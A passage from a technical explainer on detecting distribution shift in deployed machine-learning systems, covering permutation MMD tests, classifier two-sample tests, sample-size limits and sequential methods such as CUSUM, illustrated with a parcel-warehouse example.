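| 1, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 6 | −0.02 |
| 1, 2, 7 | 3, 6, 8 | −0.11 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 2, 7, 8 | −0.11 |
| 1, 3, 8 | 2, 6, 7 | −0.25 |
| 1, 6, 8 | 2, 3, 7 | −0.25 |
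| 1, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 8 | −0.27 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 2, 6, 8 | −0.28 |

The real division has the highest MMD² of the ten, so the p-value is 1/10. This is the lowest p-value possible with three parcels in each sample, so a test at the 5% level can't raise an alarm even though the two samples don't overlap. Adding a 4 kg parcel to the reference sample and a 9 kg parcel to the window gives 35 possible divisions. The real division again has the highest MMD², and the p-value drops to 1/35, or about 0.029.

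Two samples of 100 allow about 10⁵⁹ arrangements, so in practice the test draws some of them at random. If b out of B shuffles give an MMD² at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where the added 1 counts the real arrangement. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) uses this formula to compare sets of gene sequences. MMD can be applied to sequences because it requires only a measure of similarity, not a list of numbers.

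Permutation is attractive because its false-alarm rate is at most α at any sample size, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains, and this remains true when the shuffles are a random selection. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) uses permutation for the same reason, instead of thresholds that are only approximately right in large samples. The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If each pallet holds only fragile or only sturdy parcels, shuffling individual parcels breaks up the pallets and makes chance differences look smaller than they are, which causes too many false alarms.

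### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

Another joint test checks whether a classifier can learn to distinguish reference inputs from recent ones. If it can, the two distributions must differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The operator takes equal numbers of reference and window inputs, labels them 0 and 1 respectively, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a held-out set. The classifier is trained on the first set, and its accuracy on the second is the test statistic.

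If nothing has shifted, a model can't predict which sample an input came from better than chance, and the number of correct predictions among n held-out inputs follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. With 200 held-out inputs, the 5% threshold is 113 correct predictions, or 56.5%. Using equal numbers of inputs from each sample matters because, if 90% came from the reference sample, a model that always predicted "reference" would be right 90% of the time.

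If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the test has a power of approximately

Φ( (ε√n − ½ Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 200 held-out inputs and α = 5%, a true accuracy of 60% gives a power of 89%, and a true accuracy of 55% gives 41%. The operator therefore faces a trade-off. More training data can raise ε, but they leave a smaller n for the test. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method did badly with windows of up to 100 images, where neither half of the data is large. Training a network is also not always worthwhile. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared samples of single numbers from a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed one, a variant of the KS test did best.

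The classifier can also help explain an alarm, because the operator can look at the inputs it most confidently assigns to the window. Rabanser and colleagues did this after their tests raised an alarm on MNIST's original split into training and test images, which should be random. Many of the images the classifier picked out were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

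Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that the distance of the classifier test's accuracy from ½ is exactly the MMD for a crude kernel. This kernel equals ¼ if the classifier assigns both inputs to the reference sample and 0 otherwise. It ignores confidence, so an input classified with near certainty counts no more than one close to the decision boundary. Comparing the classifier's average score on the two samples keeps some of the information about confidence.

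### Why distances lose power in high dimension

Gretton and colleagues reported good results with MMD on high-dimensional data and small samples. One argument for expecting this is that the error in estimating MMD² has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions. Reddi and colleagues reply that an accurate estimate does not guarantee a powerful test. An error of 0.001 is harmless if the true MMD² is 0.1, but if the true value is 0.0005, the estimate cannot be distinguished from zero.

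They calculated how small the true value becomes. Take two normal distributions in d dimensions with standard deviation σ in every direction and means a distance δ apart. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is δ²/(2σ²) whatever d is, so in that sense the problem is equally hard in any dimension. The median rule gives a bandwidth of about σ√(2d), and then

MMD² ≈ δ² / (e σ² (d + 2)).

For δ = σ, this is 0.011 with 32 dimensions and 0.0005 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Chance variation in the estimate also shrinks as d grows, but only in proportion to 1/√d, so the shift becomes harder to distinguish from noise.

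Changing the bandwidth does not solve the problem. A bandwidth much smaller than the median rule's makes MMD² shrink exponentially with the dimension d, and a much larger one still makes it shrink faster than 1/d. The median rule was the best choice in this example, but in another, with Laplace distributions and a similar kernel, much larger bandwidths gave more power, though power still fell as d grew.

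Related tests have a similar weakness. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) examines a distance-based test for independence between two high-dimensional vectors. The test has only trivial power when the vectors depend on each other non-linearly but no component of one is correlated with any component of the other.

### Kernels learned from data

A Gaussian kernel treats every direction and every region of the space alike. Liu and colleagues give the example of two distributions that each consist of nine clusters in the same places, but with clusters of different shapes. The kernel smooths over the shapes, so the test needs a great many samples. Their remedy is to learn the kernel:

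k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The network can learn to ignore dimensions that the shift does not affect. The ε term ensures that the kernel is characteristic even if training goes wrong.

Training maximizes MMD²/σ₁, where σ₁ measures how much the estimate varies when the shift is present. For large samples, the kernel with the highest ratio gives the most powerful test. Maximizing MMD² alone would not work, because multiplying the kernel by ten raises MMD² tenfold without improving the test. The operator trains the kernel on part of each sample and runs the permutation test on the rest. Testing on the training data would be invalid, because the kernel would have been fitted to chance differences between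 the samples.

Liu and colleagues compared photographs from CIFAR-10 with photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection intended to match it. The learned kernel detected the difference in 74% of trials, compared with 32% for a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth and 45% to 53% for two classifier tests. It also did better when two mixtures of normal distributions in ten dimensions differed only in the covariance of one pair of dimensions, with a detection rate of 66%, compared with 47% for the test on classifier accuracy. On particle-physics data with only four numbers per event, it barely improved on the Gaussian kernel, detecting 40% compared with 38% with 3,000 events.

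These gains depend on having examples of the shift to learn from. In the CIFAR comparison, the kernel was trained on 1,000 images from each collection before the test on another 1,031. An operator with a window of 100 inputs would have to set aside some of them for training, or train the kernel beforehand on simulated shifts and hope the real one is similar.

### Computing cost

| Test | Cost for n inputs with d numbers each |
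|---|---|
| KS on each number | d · n log n, to sort each column |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | n, to count the labels |
| MMD over all pairs | n²d for the similarities, then n² per shuffle |
| MMD with D random features | n · D · d |
| Classifier | training, then one prediction per held-out input |

The n² term makes exact MMD slow on large samples. Two samples of 1,000 contain about two million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 contain about 20 billion. The detector can store the similarities and reuse them for every shuffle, but the storage required also grows with n².

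Several methods reduce the computation required. Gretton and colleagues offer a version whose running time grows only linearly with n. By using more data, it can reach a given power with less computation. Random Fourier features replace each input with the values of D randomly chosen waves at that input, and the squared distance between the two samples' average features approximates MMD². *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) instead bases its approximation on a small subset of the data points. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) changes the statistic so that the shuffles are unnecessary, which makes the test hundreds of times faster but reduces its power by a factor of about √2.

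### Joint tests on an e-commerce table

Pullu and colleagues also compared five tests on a much larger dataset, a table of about 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They ran the tests on 11 numbers from each row, including three identifiers, six measures of similarity between products, and an artificial yes-or-no label.

The label was initially "yes" if a collection of products had any visual similarity to the product it was built around, which was true of 22% of rows. Partway through the table, the researchers began to switch some rows to a rule based on textual similarity, which was true of 45%, and left the other columns unchanged. The switch was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. Each pattern had a strong version that changed 5% to 10% of all labels and a weak version that changed 0.3% to 0.6%. The researchers divided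 the table into 50 windows of about 2.75 million rows and compared each window with a fixed reference sample.

MMD with random features gave the best results. In the strong versions, it flagged 80.4% of shifted windows and 3.2% of unshifted ones, and took 2.7 seconds per window. The sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the difference between the samples along random directions, flagged 82.7% of shifted windows but also about 10% of unshifted ones.

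The other three tests were useless in this setting. KS tests on each column, KS tests on random projections and exact MMD on subsamples of 3,000 rows all raised alarms in 98% to 100% of unshifted windows. Pullu and colleagues traced the failure of the column-by-column tests to the identifiers. They had compared the first rows of the reference table with the first rows of each window, and the KS gap between the identifiers in these rows was about 0.20 whether or not the labels had shifted. The gap for the shifted label was only about 0.06. The KS test correctly detected a difference between the samples, but that difference came from how the researchers chose the rows. They have no firm explanation for the failure of exact MMD, which had worked well when they repeated the *Failing Loudly* experiments.

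The percentages are therefore weaker evidence about the relative merits of KS and MMD than they appear. The researchers used unshifted windows from the same table to set the threshold for MMD with random features, but left the other tests at their default settings. The study also doesn't prove that joint tests were necessary, because the switch changed the overall share of "yes" labels as well. A test on the label column alone might have detected that change, and Pullu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two effects.

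One of the windows before the switch raised an alarm in every scenario. Its collections were 19% larger than average and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower, so the alarms counted as false reflected a real difference in the retailer's data. In the weak versions of the scenarios, MMD with random features detected none of the shifted windows, even with millions of rows in each. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario only once and tried no intermediate strengths, so they could not say how large a shift must be for the test to detect it.

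## How many observations a test needs

A larger window gives a test more power but takes longer to fill, so an operator usually wants the smallest window with enough power. The size needed depends mainly on how much the affected inputs have changed and what share of the window they make up. Rabanser and colleagues varied both in *Failing Loudly*, and later studies still use their results as a baseline.

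### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes, and simulated ten shifts:

- random noise at three strengths, with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100
- rotating, moving and zooming the images, also at three strengths
- small adversarial alterations designed to make a classifier err
- a "knock-out", which removes images of one class
- a knock-out combined with a medium transformation of half the images
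- a window containing only one class, with a medium transformation of some images

Each shift came in versions that affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The windows ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and the significance level was 5%. To check that the results were robust, the researchers averaged them over five random splits of the data, so that the same type of shift affected different images in each split.

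KS tests on a classifier's soft outputs, with the Bonferroni correction, did best overall. Their detection rates were as follows:

| Window size | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Small shifts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Medium shifts | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
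| Large shifts | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10% affected | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50% affected | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 100% affected | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

To reach a detection rate of 0.54, the test needed 20 images for large shifts and 10,000 for small ones (the weakest noise, the weakest transformation and the knock-out). MMD did best on the outputs of an untrained encoder, where its detection rate rose from 0.20 with 10 images to 0.43 with 100 and 0.61 with 1,000.

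The detection rate is the share of shifted windows that raise an alarm. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random in 5% of windows would have a detection rate of 0.05. The rate of 0.19 with 10 images is therefore well above chance, though far too low to rely on. Rabanser and colleagues describe rates above 0.5 as better than chance, which is misleading because it suggests that chance is 0.5.

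For the weakest noise, however, the detection rate was only 0.10 even with 10,000 images. Each rate for a single type of shift comes from about 30 runs (two datasets, three proportions of affected images and five splits), so 0.10 means three alarms. False alarms alone would produce three or more 19% of the time, so it's not clear that the test detected this noise at all.

The overall rates also depend on which shifts the researchers included. With 100 images, the test detected every one-class window but only 7% of knock-outs, so an average of 0.47 is a poor estimate of the chance of detecting any particular shift.

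### When only part of the window has changed

The low rates in the 10% row have a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose that a share δ of inputs comes from a new source and the rest are as before. Let F_ref be the cumulative distribution of one number in the representation under reference conditions, and G its distribution among the affected inputs. The current distribution is then

F_now(z) = (1 − δ) · F_ref(z) + δ · G(z),

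and its gap from the reference distribution is

|F_ref(z) − F_now(z)| = δ · |F_ref(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ.

The gap reaches δ only if the affected inputs don't overlap with the ordinary ones, for example if every parcel from a new supplier is heavier than every other parcel.

With n reference inputs and m window inputs, the factor √((n + m)/(nm)) in the KS threshold is close to 1/√m if the reference sample is very large. With α = 5%, the threshold is then about 1.36/√m for a single number, and 1.89/√m after a Bonferroni correction for 32 numbers. The largest possible gap equals the corrected threshold when

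m = (1.89/δ)².

The test needs a window of about 360 inputs if the shift affects 10% of them, and 36,000 if it affects 1%. Halving the affected share quadruples the required window. Even with a window of the required size, the test can miss the shift, because the observed gap varies by chance around the true one.

The correction for multiple tests matters less. Testing one number instead of 32 would halve the window required, and testing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would multiply it by about 1.6.

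Detecting most shifts requires larger windows than these, because the affected inputs overlap with the ordinary ones. Suppose weights are normally distributed and the affected parcels are one standard deviation heavier on average. The gap is then only 0.38δ, so the window has to be about seven times as large.

The knock-out results fit this calculation well. Each class makes up about a tenth of the images, so removing one entirely changes the distribution by at most 0.10. Removing half of it changes the distribution by at most 0.047, and removing a tenth by at most 0.009. With a correction for the classifier's ten outputs, the formula gives minimum windows of about 300, 1,300 and 36,000 images. The test should therefore detect only the complete knock-out, a third of the cases, with a window of 500, and also the half knock-out, for two thirds in total, with a window of 10,000. The actual detection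 rates were 0.33 and 0.70.

The table's 10% row overstates how well the test detects small shifts. Two of the ten shifts alter much more than 10% of the data in every version: one always transforms half the images, and the other always removes nine classes. With windows of 100, the test's average detection rates for these two shifts were 0.93 and 1.00. If those rates also held in the 10% versions, the two shifts contributed about 0.19 of the overall rate of 0.25. The detection rate for the other eight would then be only about 0.07, barely above the false-alarm rate.

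### Rare anomalies

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might work better when only 10% of inputs are affected. The KS statistic uses only the order of the values, so a parcel weighing 500 kg counts for no more than one slightly heavier than the rest. A per-input monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the 500 kg parcel arrives.

If anomalies are unmistakable, the operator only has to wait for one to turn up, which takes 1/δ inputs on average. The table compares this with the windows at which the true KS gap equals the threshold:

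| Affected share | Inputs for a 95% chance of at least one anomaly | KS on one number, no overlap | KS on 32 numbers, no overlap | KS on 32 numbers, mean moved by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 180 | 360 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 59 | 740 | 1,400 | 9,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 18,000 | 36,000 | 240,000 |

A per-input monitor loses most of this advantage when anomalies resemble ordinary inputs. Suppose it flags 5% of ordinary parcels and 50% of affected ones. If 1% of parcels are affected, the share it flags rises from 5% to 5.45%. A single flag is then weak evidence, so the operator has to count flags over a long period, which is again a batch-level test, with the flag as the representation. To detect the increase 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator would need about 26,000 parcels.

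Real per-input detectors can be much worse than this hypothetical one. Almansour and Tonguz tried six of them on two collections of aerial photographs. When they set the threshold so that a detector classified 95% of one collection correctly, it misclassified 83% to 88% of the other.

### The size of the reference sample

The calculations so far assume a very large reference sample. In general, the KS threshold for samples of sizes n and m is proportional to √(1/n + 1/m), so a small reference sample reduces the test's sensitivity as much as an equally small window does. If the two samples are the same size, each must be twice as large as the window would need to be with an unlimited reference sample. If the reference sample is ten times the size of the window, the window needs to be only 10% larger than in the unlimited case.

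A small reference sample also limits which shifts the test can detect, however many recent inputs the operator collects. With 1,000 reference inputs and 32 numbers tested, the threshold never falls below 1.89/√1,000, or 0.06. A shift that affects 5% of inputs has a gap of at most 0.05, so the test cannot detect it reliably. Detecting a shift that affects 1% of inputs requires more than 36,000 reference inputs.

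These thresholds come from a large-sample approximation, and Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, examined how well it works in small samples. The approximation implies that, when nothing has shifted, the probability of a KS gap of at least D is no more than

2 · exp(−2D² · nm/(n + m)).

They proved this for two samples of equal size with at least 458 inputs each. For smaller samples of equal size, the true probability can be slightly higher than the formula gives. For samples of unequal size, they checked every combination of sizes up to 200 by computer. The formula held whenever the larger sample had at least four inputs, and it often overstated the probability a little. An operator whose reference sample is larger than the window can therefore expect slightly fewer false alarms than the formula implies.

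As in the permutation example, two samples of equal size need at least four inputs each to raise an alarm at the 5% level. After a correction for testing 32 numbers, each sample needs at least seven.

### Limits that no test can beat

A better test than KS may need fewer inputs, but only up to a point. Suppose that the operator knows both distributions exactly and only has to decide which of them produced the window. The difficulty depends on the squared Hellinger distance between them,

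H² = 1 − Σ √(p(x) · q(x)),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) restates a classic result about this problem. To bring the sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities below 1/10, even the best test needs about 1/H² inputs, up to a constant factor.

This explains the contrast between unmistakable and ambiguous anomalies. If a share δ of inputs falls where ordinary inputs never do, H² is about δ/2, so the number of inputs required grows as 1/δ. If the affected inputs overlap with ordinary ones, H² is generally proportional to δ², so the number grows as 1/δ². In the example where 1% of parcels are heavier by one standard deviation, an ideal test would need roughly 60,000 parcels to keep both error rates at 5%. That is about a quarter of the 240,000 in the table, but still impractical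 for many systems.

Operators often want a much lower false-alarm rate than miss rate, because the test runs many times. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) derives a formula that extends the classic result to unequal error rates. In the parcel example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% while keeping power at 95% would roughly double the number of parcels required.

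In practice, the operator doesn't know the new distribution in advance, which makes the problem harder. Suppose that each input falls into one of C categories, and let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new category probabilities. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that two samples of equal size must each contain about

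max( C^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), C^(1/2) / ε² )

inputs, again up to a constant factor. They also constructed a test that achieves this.

A larger reference sample reduces the window required. Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, showed that with n reference inputs, where n is at least C^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and ε is not too small, the window must contain about

max( C / (√n · ε²), √C / ε² )

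inputs. The second term doesn't depend on n, so it remains even if the operator knows the reference distribution perfectly.

Suppose a warehouse handles 10,000 equally common products. Half of them then stop arriving and the others become twice as common, which gives ε = 1. Ignoring constant factors, two samples of equal size would need about 460 parcels each. With 10,000 reference parcels, a window of about 100 would be enough, and a larger reference sample would not reduce the window size.

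The limit of √C arises because an operator who doesn't know which products might disappear learns nothing from a window in which every product is different. A window of 100 parcels contains on average 0.5 pairs of parcels with the same product before the change and 1 pair after it, which is too small a difference to notice. With 400 parcels, the averages are 8 and 16.

These limits apply to the hardest cases, and some reference distributions are easier to monitor. Bhattacharya and Valiant describe a result in which the number of inputs needed to test against a known reference distribution depends on how spread out its probabilities are. If almost all ordinary inputs fall into a single category, about 1/ε inputs are enough, much as for unmistakable anomalies.

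However, a test that tolerates small shifts can need many more inputs. An operator may want an alarm only if the distributions differ substantially, since small differences are common and often harmless. Bhattacharya and Valiant note that distinguishing ε ≤ 0.1 from ε ≥ 0.9 takes on the order of C/log C inputs, even when the reference distribution is known and uniform. Distinguishing ε = 0 from ε ≥ 0.9 takes only about √C. For 10,000 products, this is roughly 1,100 inputs compared with 100, before constant factors.

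For continuous data, the cost of detecting an arbitrary difference rises steeply with the number of dimensions. According to *Density estimation using the perceptron* (2023), the optimal sample size for smooth distributions in d dimensions grows as

ε^(−(2β + d/2)/β),

where ε is now the size of the smallest difference to be detected and β measures how smooth the distributions are. With β = 1, halving ε multiplies the required sample by about 6 in one dimension and by about 260,000 in 32 dimensions. No practical detector could meet such a requirement. Tests on 32 numbers work in practice because many real shifts are much easier to find than the worst case, for instance because they move the average of some of the numbers. An operator using such a test should not expect it to detect every shift of a given size.

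### Later experiments with different window sizes

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of *Failing Loudly* in 2026, and their detection rates differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. Their results also show that a test needs more images when a smaller fraction of them has shifted. In KS tests on pixels, the median p-value for added noise fell below 5% with 50 images when all were noisy, 200 when half were, and 10,000 when 10% were. If the required number grows as 1/δ², where δ is the fraction of noisy images, the 50-image result implies 200 images for the second case and 5,000 for the third. The third result is consistent with this, because the researchers tried no window sizes between 1,000 and 10,000.

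The results were similar for rotated, moved and zoomed images. The KS test needed 200 images to detect the shift when all of them were transformed and 500 when half were. When 10% were transformed, even 10,000 images were not enough.

A test can use a smaller window if the designer knows what kind of change to expect. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, designed a detector that looks for a drop in a classifier's confidence. It uses the reference sample to choose ten confidence levels and to calculate a lower limit on the share of ordinary images that should exceed each level. It then measures how far the shares in the window fall below these limits.

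The experiments on this detector used 49,000 reference images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The shifted windows contained noisy, rotated, shrunken or adversarial images, or photographs from two collections that are difficult for classifiers. The table gives the percentage chance that each method rated a random shifted window as more suspicious than a random unshifted one, where guessing would score 50.

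| Window size | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence limits | 78 | 88 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| KS on soft outputs | 61 | 73 | 87 | 89 | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| MMD on soft outputs | 54 | 62 | 73 | 73 | 79 | 83 | 85 |
| Average confidence | 56 | 72 | 71 | 77 | 84 | 87 | 88 |

These figures are for one network, ResNet50. With a different network, the new method scored 89 using only 10 images. However, it would miss a shift that made the classifier more confident. The comparison was also unfair to MMD, because the researchers limited its reference sample to 1,000 images to save computing time.

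The scores don't depend on a threshold, so they can't be compared directly with the detection rates in *Failing Loudly*. A detector can rank windows well and still miss many shifts at a 5% false-alarm rate. The simulated shifts also altered every image in the window, so the experiment does not measure how well the method detects shifts that affect only some of the images.

The remote-sensing study by Almansour and Tonguz used small windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs. Detection rates generally rose with window size, but the methods differed widely. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared differences between two cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 photographs. A detector based on the Hellinger distance had a low rate in the smallest windows and improved in larger ones. Detection rates also depended on the network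 and the new collection of photographs, so a method that works well with 16 photographs in one setting may not in another.

Here too, every photograph in a shifted window came from the new collection. For comparison, a KS test on 32 numbers with a window of 16 and a large reference sample needs a gap of 0.47 to raise an alarm. Such a small window cannot reveal a change that affects only a tenth of the inputs. The detection rate covers only shifted windows, so a detector with a lax threshold could score well by raising alarms often.

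Text can require larger windows. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses KS tests to compare how uncertain language models are about each token (a word or part of a word) in hallucinated and accurate output. The median gap across 80 combinations of model and dataset was 0.10. With samples of equal size, a gap of 0.10 reaches the 5% threshold at about 370 tokens per sample, assuming the tokens are independent. The experiments used samples of 50 to 10,000 tokens, and 65% of the tests gave a significant result. For some combinations, the test was still unreliable at 10,000 tokens, where the threshold is a gap of 0.019.

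All these calculations assume that unshifted windows differ only by chance. But in the Trendyol experiment, real differences between unshifted windows limited what the MMD test could detect. In the weak scenarios, the share of "yes" labels rose by about 0.6 percentage points once the switch was complete. With a random reference sample of 100,000 rows, this is more than four standard errors, so a test on the label column alone could have detected it. But Pullu and colleagues had set the MMD threshold at about 15 times the average score of an unshifted window, mainly because of one unusual window with a high score before the switch. Adding rows to each window would have reduced sampling error but not the real differences between windows.

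## Testing repeatedly as the stream arrives

A deployed system keeps receiving inputs, so the operator has to test one window after another, and each test could raise a false alarm. If nothing has shifted and the operator tests 20 independent windows at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With windows of 100 parcels, a warehouse that handles 2,000 parcels a day would get one false alarm a day on average.

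A Bonferroni correction would test each of the 20 windows at 0.25%, but a stream has no fixed number of windows. The operator could halve the significance level each time, to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. By the tenth window the level would be 0.005%, and only a very large shift would raise an alarm. The operator could instead add inputs to a single growing window and recompute an ordinary p-value each time, but some p-value would eventually fall below 5% by chance. Statisticians call this the problem of optional stopping. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that it also arises when people query a deployed language model repeatedly.

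Methods for streams control false alarms in one of two ways. Some limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream. Others allow occasional false alarms but guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has shifted. In either case, the goal is a short detection delay, which is the time from the start of a shift to the alarm.

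### Moving the window and the reference

Separate windows don't overlap. If a shift starts near the beginning of a window of 100 inputs, the first window to contain only shifted inputs may not be complete until 199 inputs later. A sliding window holds the latest 100 inputs, and the operator tests it after each new input. These tests include every test on separate windows, so the first alarm, true or false, can't come later than it would with separate windows. Neighbouring sliding windows share nearly all their inputs, so the formula for independent tests doesn't apply, and the operator usually has to set the threshold by simulation.

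The reference sample can also move. Pullu and colleagues compared each window with the inputs just before it, using streams from the Harvard Dataverse, a public data archive. A rolling reference like this is useful when the operator has no sample from a period known to be normal, or expects harmless seasonal changes.

A sliding reference can hide slow drift because the reference drifts too. Suppose the share of fragile parcels rises steadily from 10% to 20% over 10,000 parcels. If the reference is always the 1,000 parcels before a 100-parcel window, its midpoint is 550 parcels behind the window's, so the expected difference between their shares is only 0.55 percentage points. The chance of an alarm stays close to the false-alarm rate throughout. With a long fixed reference, each window has an 87% chance of raising an alarm by the time the share reaches 20%.

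With a rolling reference, even a sudden shift is detectable only for a while. After another 1,000 parcels, the reference consists entirely of inputs from the new distribution and the difference disappears. Any chance peculiarity in a fixed reference, however, affects every later comparison. If the 1,000 reference parcels happen to include too few fragile ones, false alarms will come in clusters.

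### CUSUM

A window test also uses only the data inside its window. Three consecutive windows with 15 fragile parcels each would all stay below the alarm threshold of 16, even though 45 or more fragile parcels out of 300 would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) likens sliding-window kernel tests to the Shewhart chart, an early industrial quality control method that tests each measurement or batch separately.

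The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence over time instead. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works when the operator knows the distribution before the shift, f₀, and the one after it, f₁. Each input x contributes its log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

which is positive if x is more probable after the shift and negative if it is less probable. The running score starts at W₀ = 0 and follows the rule

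Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)).

The procedure raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. Because Wₙ never drops below zero, a long period without a shift does not build up a deficit that later evidence must overcome.

Suppose the operator of the parcel robot wants to detect a rise in the fragile share from 10% to 20%. A fragile parcel adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 to the score, and a sturdy one subtracts 0.12. While the share is 10%, the score changes by an average of −0.037 per parcel, so it keeps returning to zero. Once the share is 20%, the average change is +0.044 and the score climbs.

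That second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one,

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) dx,

with a sum instead of the integral for categories such as fragile and sturdy. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it measures how much evidence of the shift an average new input provides.

Setting b to ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. For a run length of 10,000 parcels, b is 9.2. At 0.044 per parcel, the score takes about 207 parcels to reach b.

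### The limit on detection delay

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden developed the first theory of the smallest possible worst-case delay in 1971. The result is that any detector with an average run length of at least γ has a delay of at least about

ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀),

and that CUSUM achieves this as γ grows. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation. Each input after the shift supplies D units of evidence on average, and a run length of γ requires ln γ units before an alarm.

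For normally distributed data whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. A shift of half a standard deviation gives D = 0.125, and with an average run length of 10,000 the limit is 9.21 / 0.125, or about 74 observations. Multiplying the run length by ten adds only 18 observations to the delay, while halving the shift quadruples it.

The formula is exact only in the limit of very long run lengths, so the figure of 74 is a guide to the order of magnitude, not a strict minimum. By a standard approximation for normal data, CUSUM with b = ln 10,000 has a delay of about 70 observations in this example, but its average run length is roughly 140,000. Lowering the threshold until the average run length is 10,000 reduces the delay to about 49.

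The table gives the average detection delay, in observations, for this CUSUM and for tests on the average of separate windows. Every method has an average run length of 10,000 observations, and each shift starts at the beginning of a window.

| Method | Shift of 0.25 standard deviations | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 10 | 930 | 150 | 19 |
| Windows of 50 | 240 | 60 | 50 |
| Windows of 100 | 180 | 100 | 100 |
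| Windows of 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| CUSUM designed for 0.5 | 200 | 49 | 18 |

Short windows suit large shifts and long windows suit small ones, a trade-off that *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also describes. CUSUM does well across the range of shift sizes because the amount of data it sums is not fixed in advance.

However, CUSUM performs this well only if the operator designs the score for roughly the right shift. A score designed for a doubling of the fragile share tends to rise only if the share exceeds 14.5%. It still tends to fall if the share rises to 12%, and it falls even faster if the share drops to 5%. For images or text, the operator seldom knows either distribution. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) extends the lower limit on delay to cases where the operator knows only that the original distribution belongs to some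 class. The delay is still at least about ln γ divided by an information term, which now compares the new distribution with the whole class.

### Kernel detectors for streams

Kernel methods avoid having to specify the new distribution. As with MMD in a single test, they represent each input by a list of features whose average changes if the distribution changes. The detector then only has to monitor an average. Jiang and Bodenham (2026), in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, describe several ways of doing this:

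- The Scan B-statistic computes MMD between the latest block of inputs and each of several reference blocks, averages the results, and divides by their normal standard deviation.
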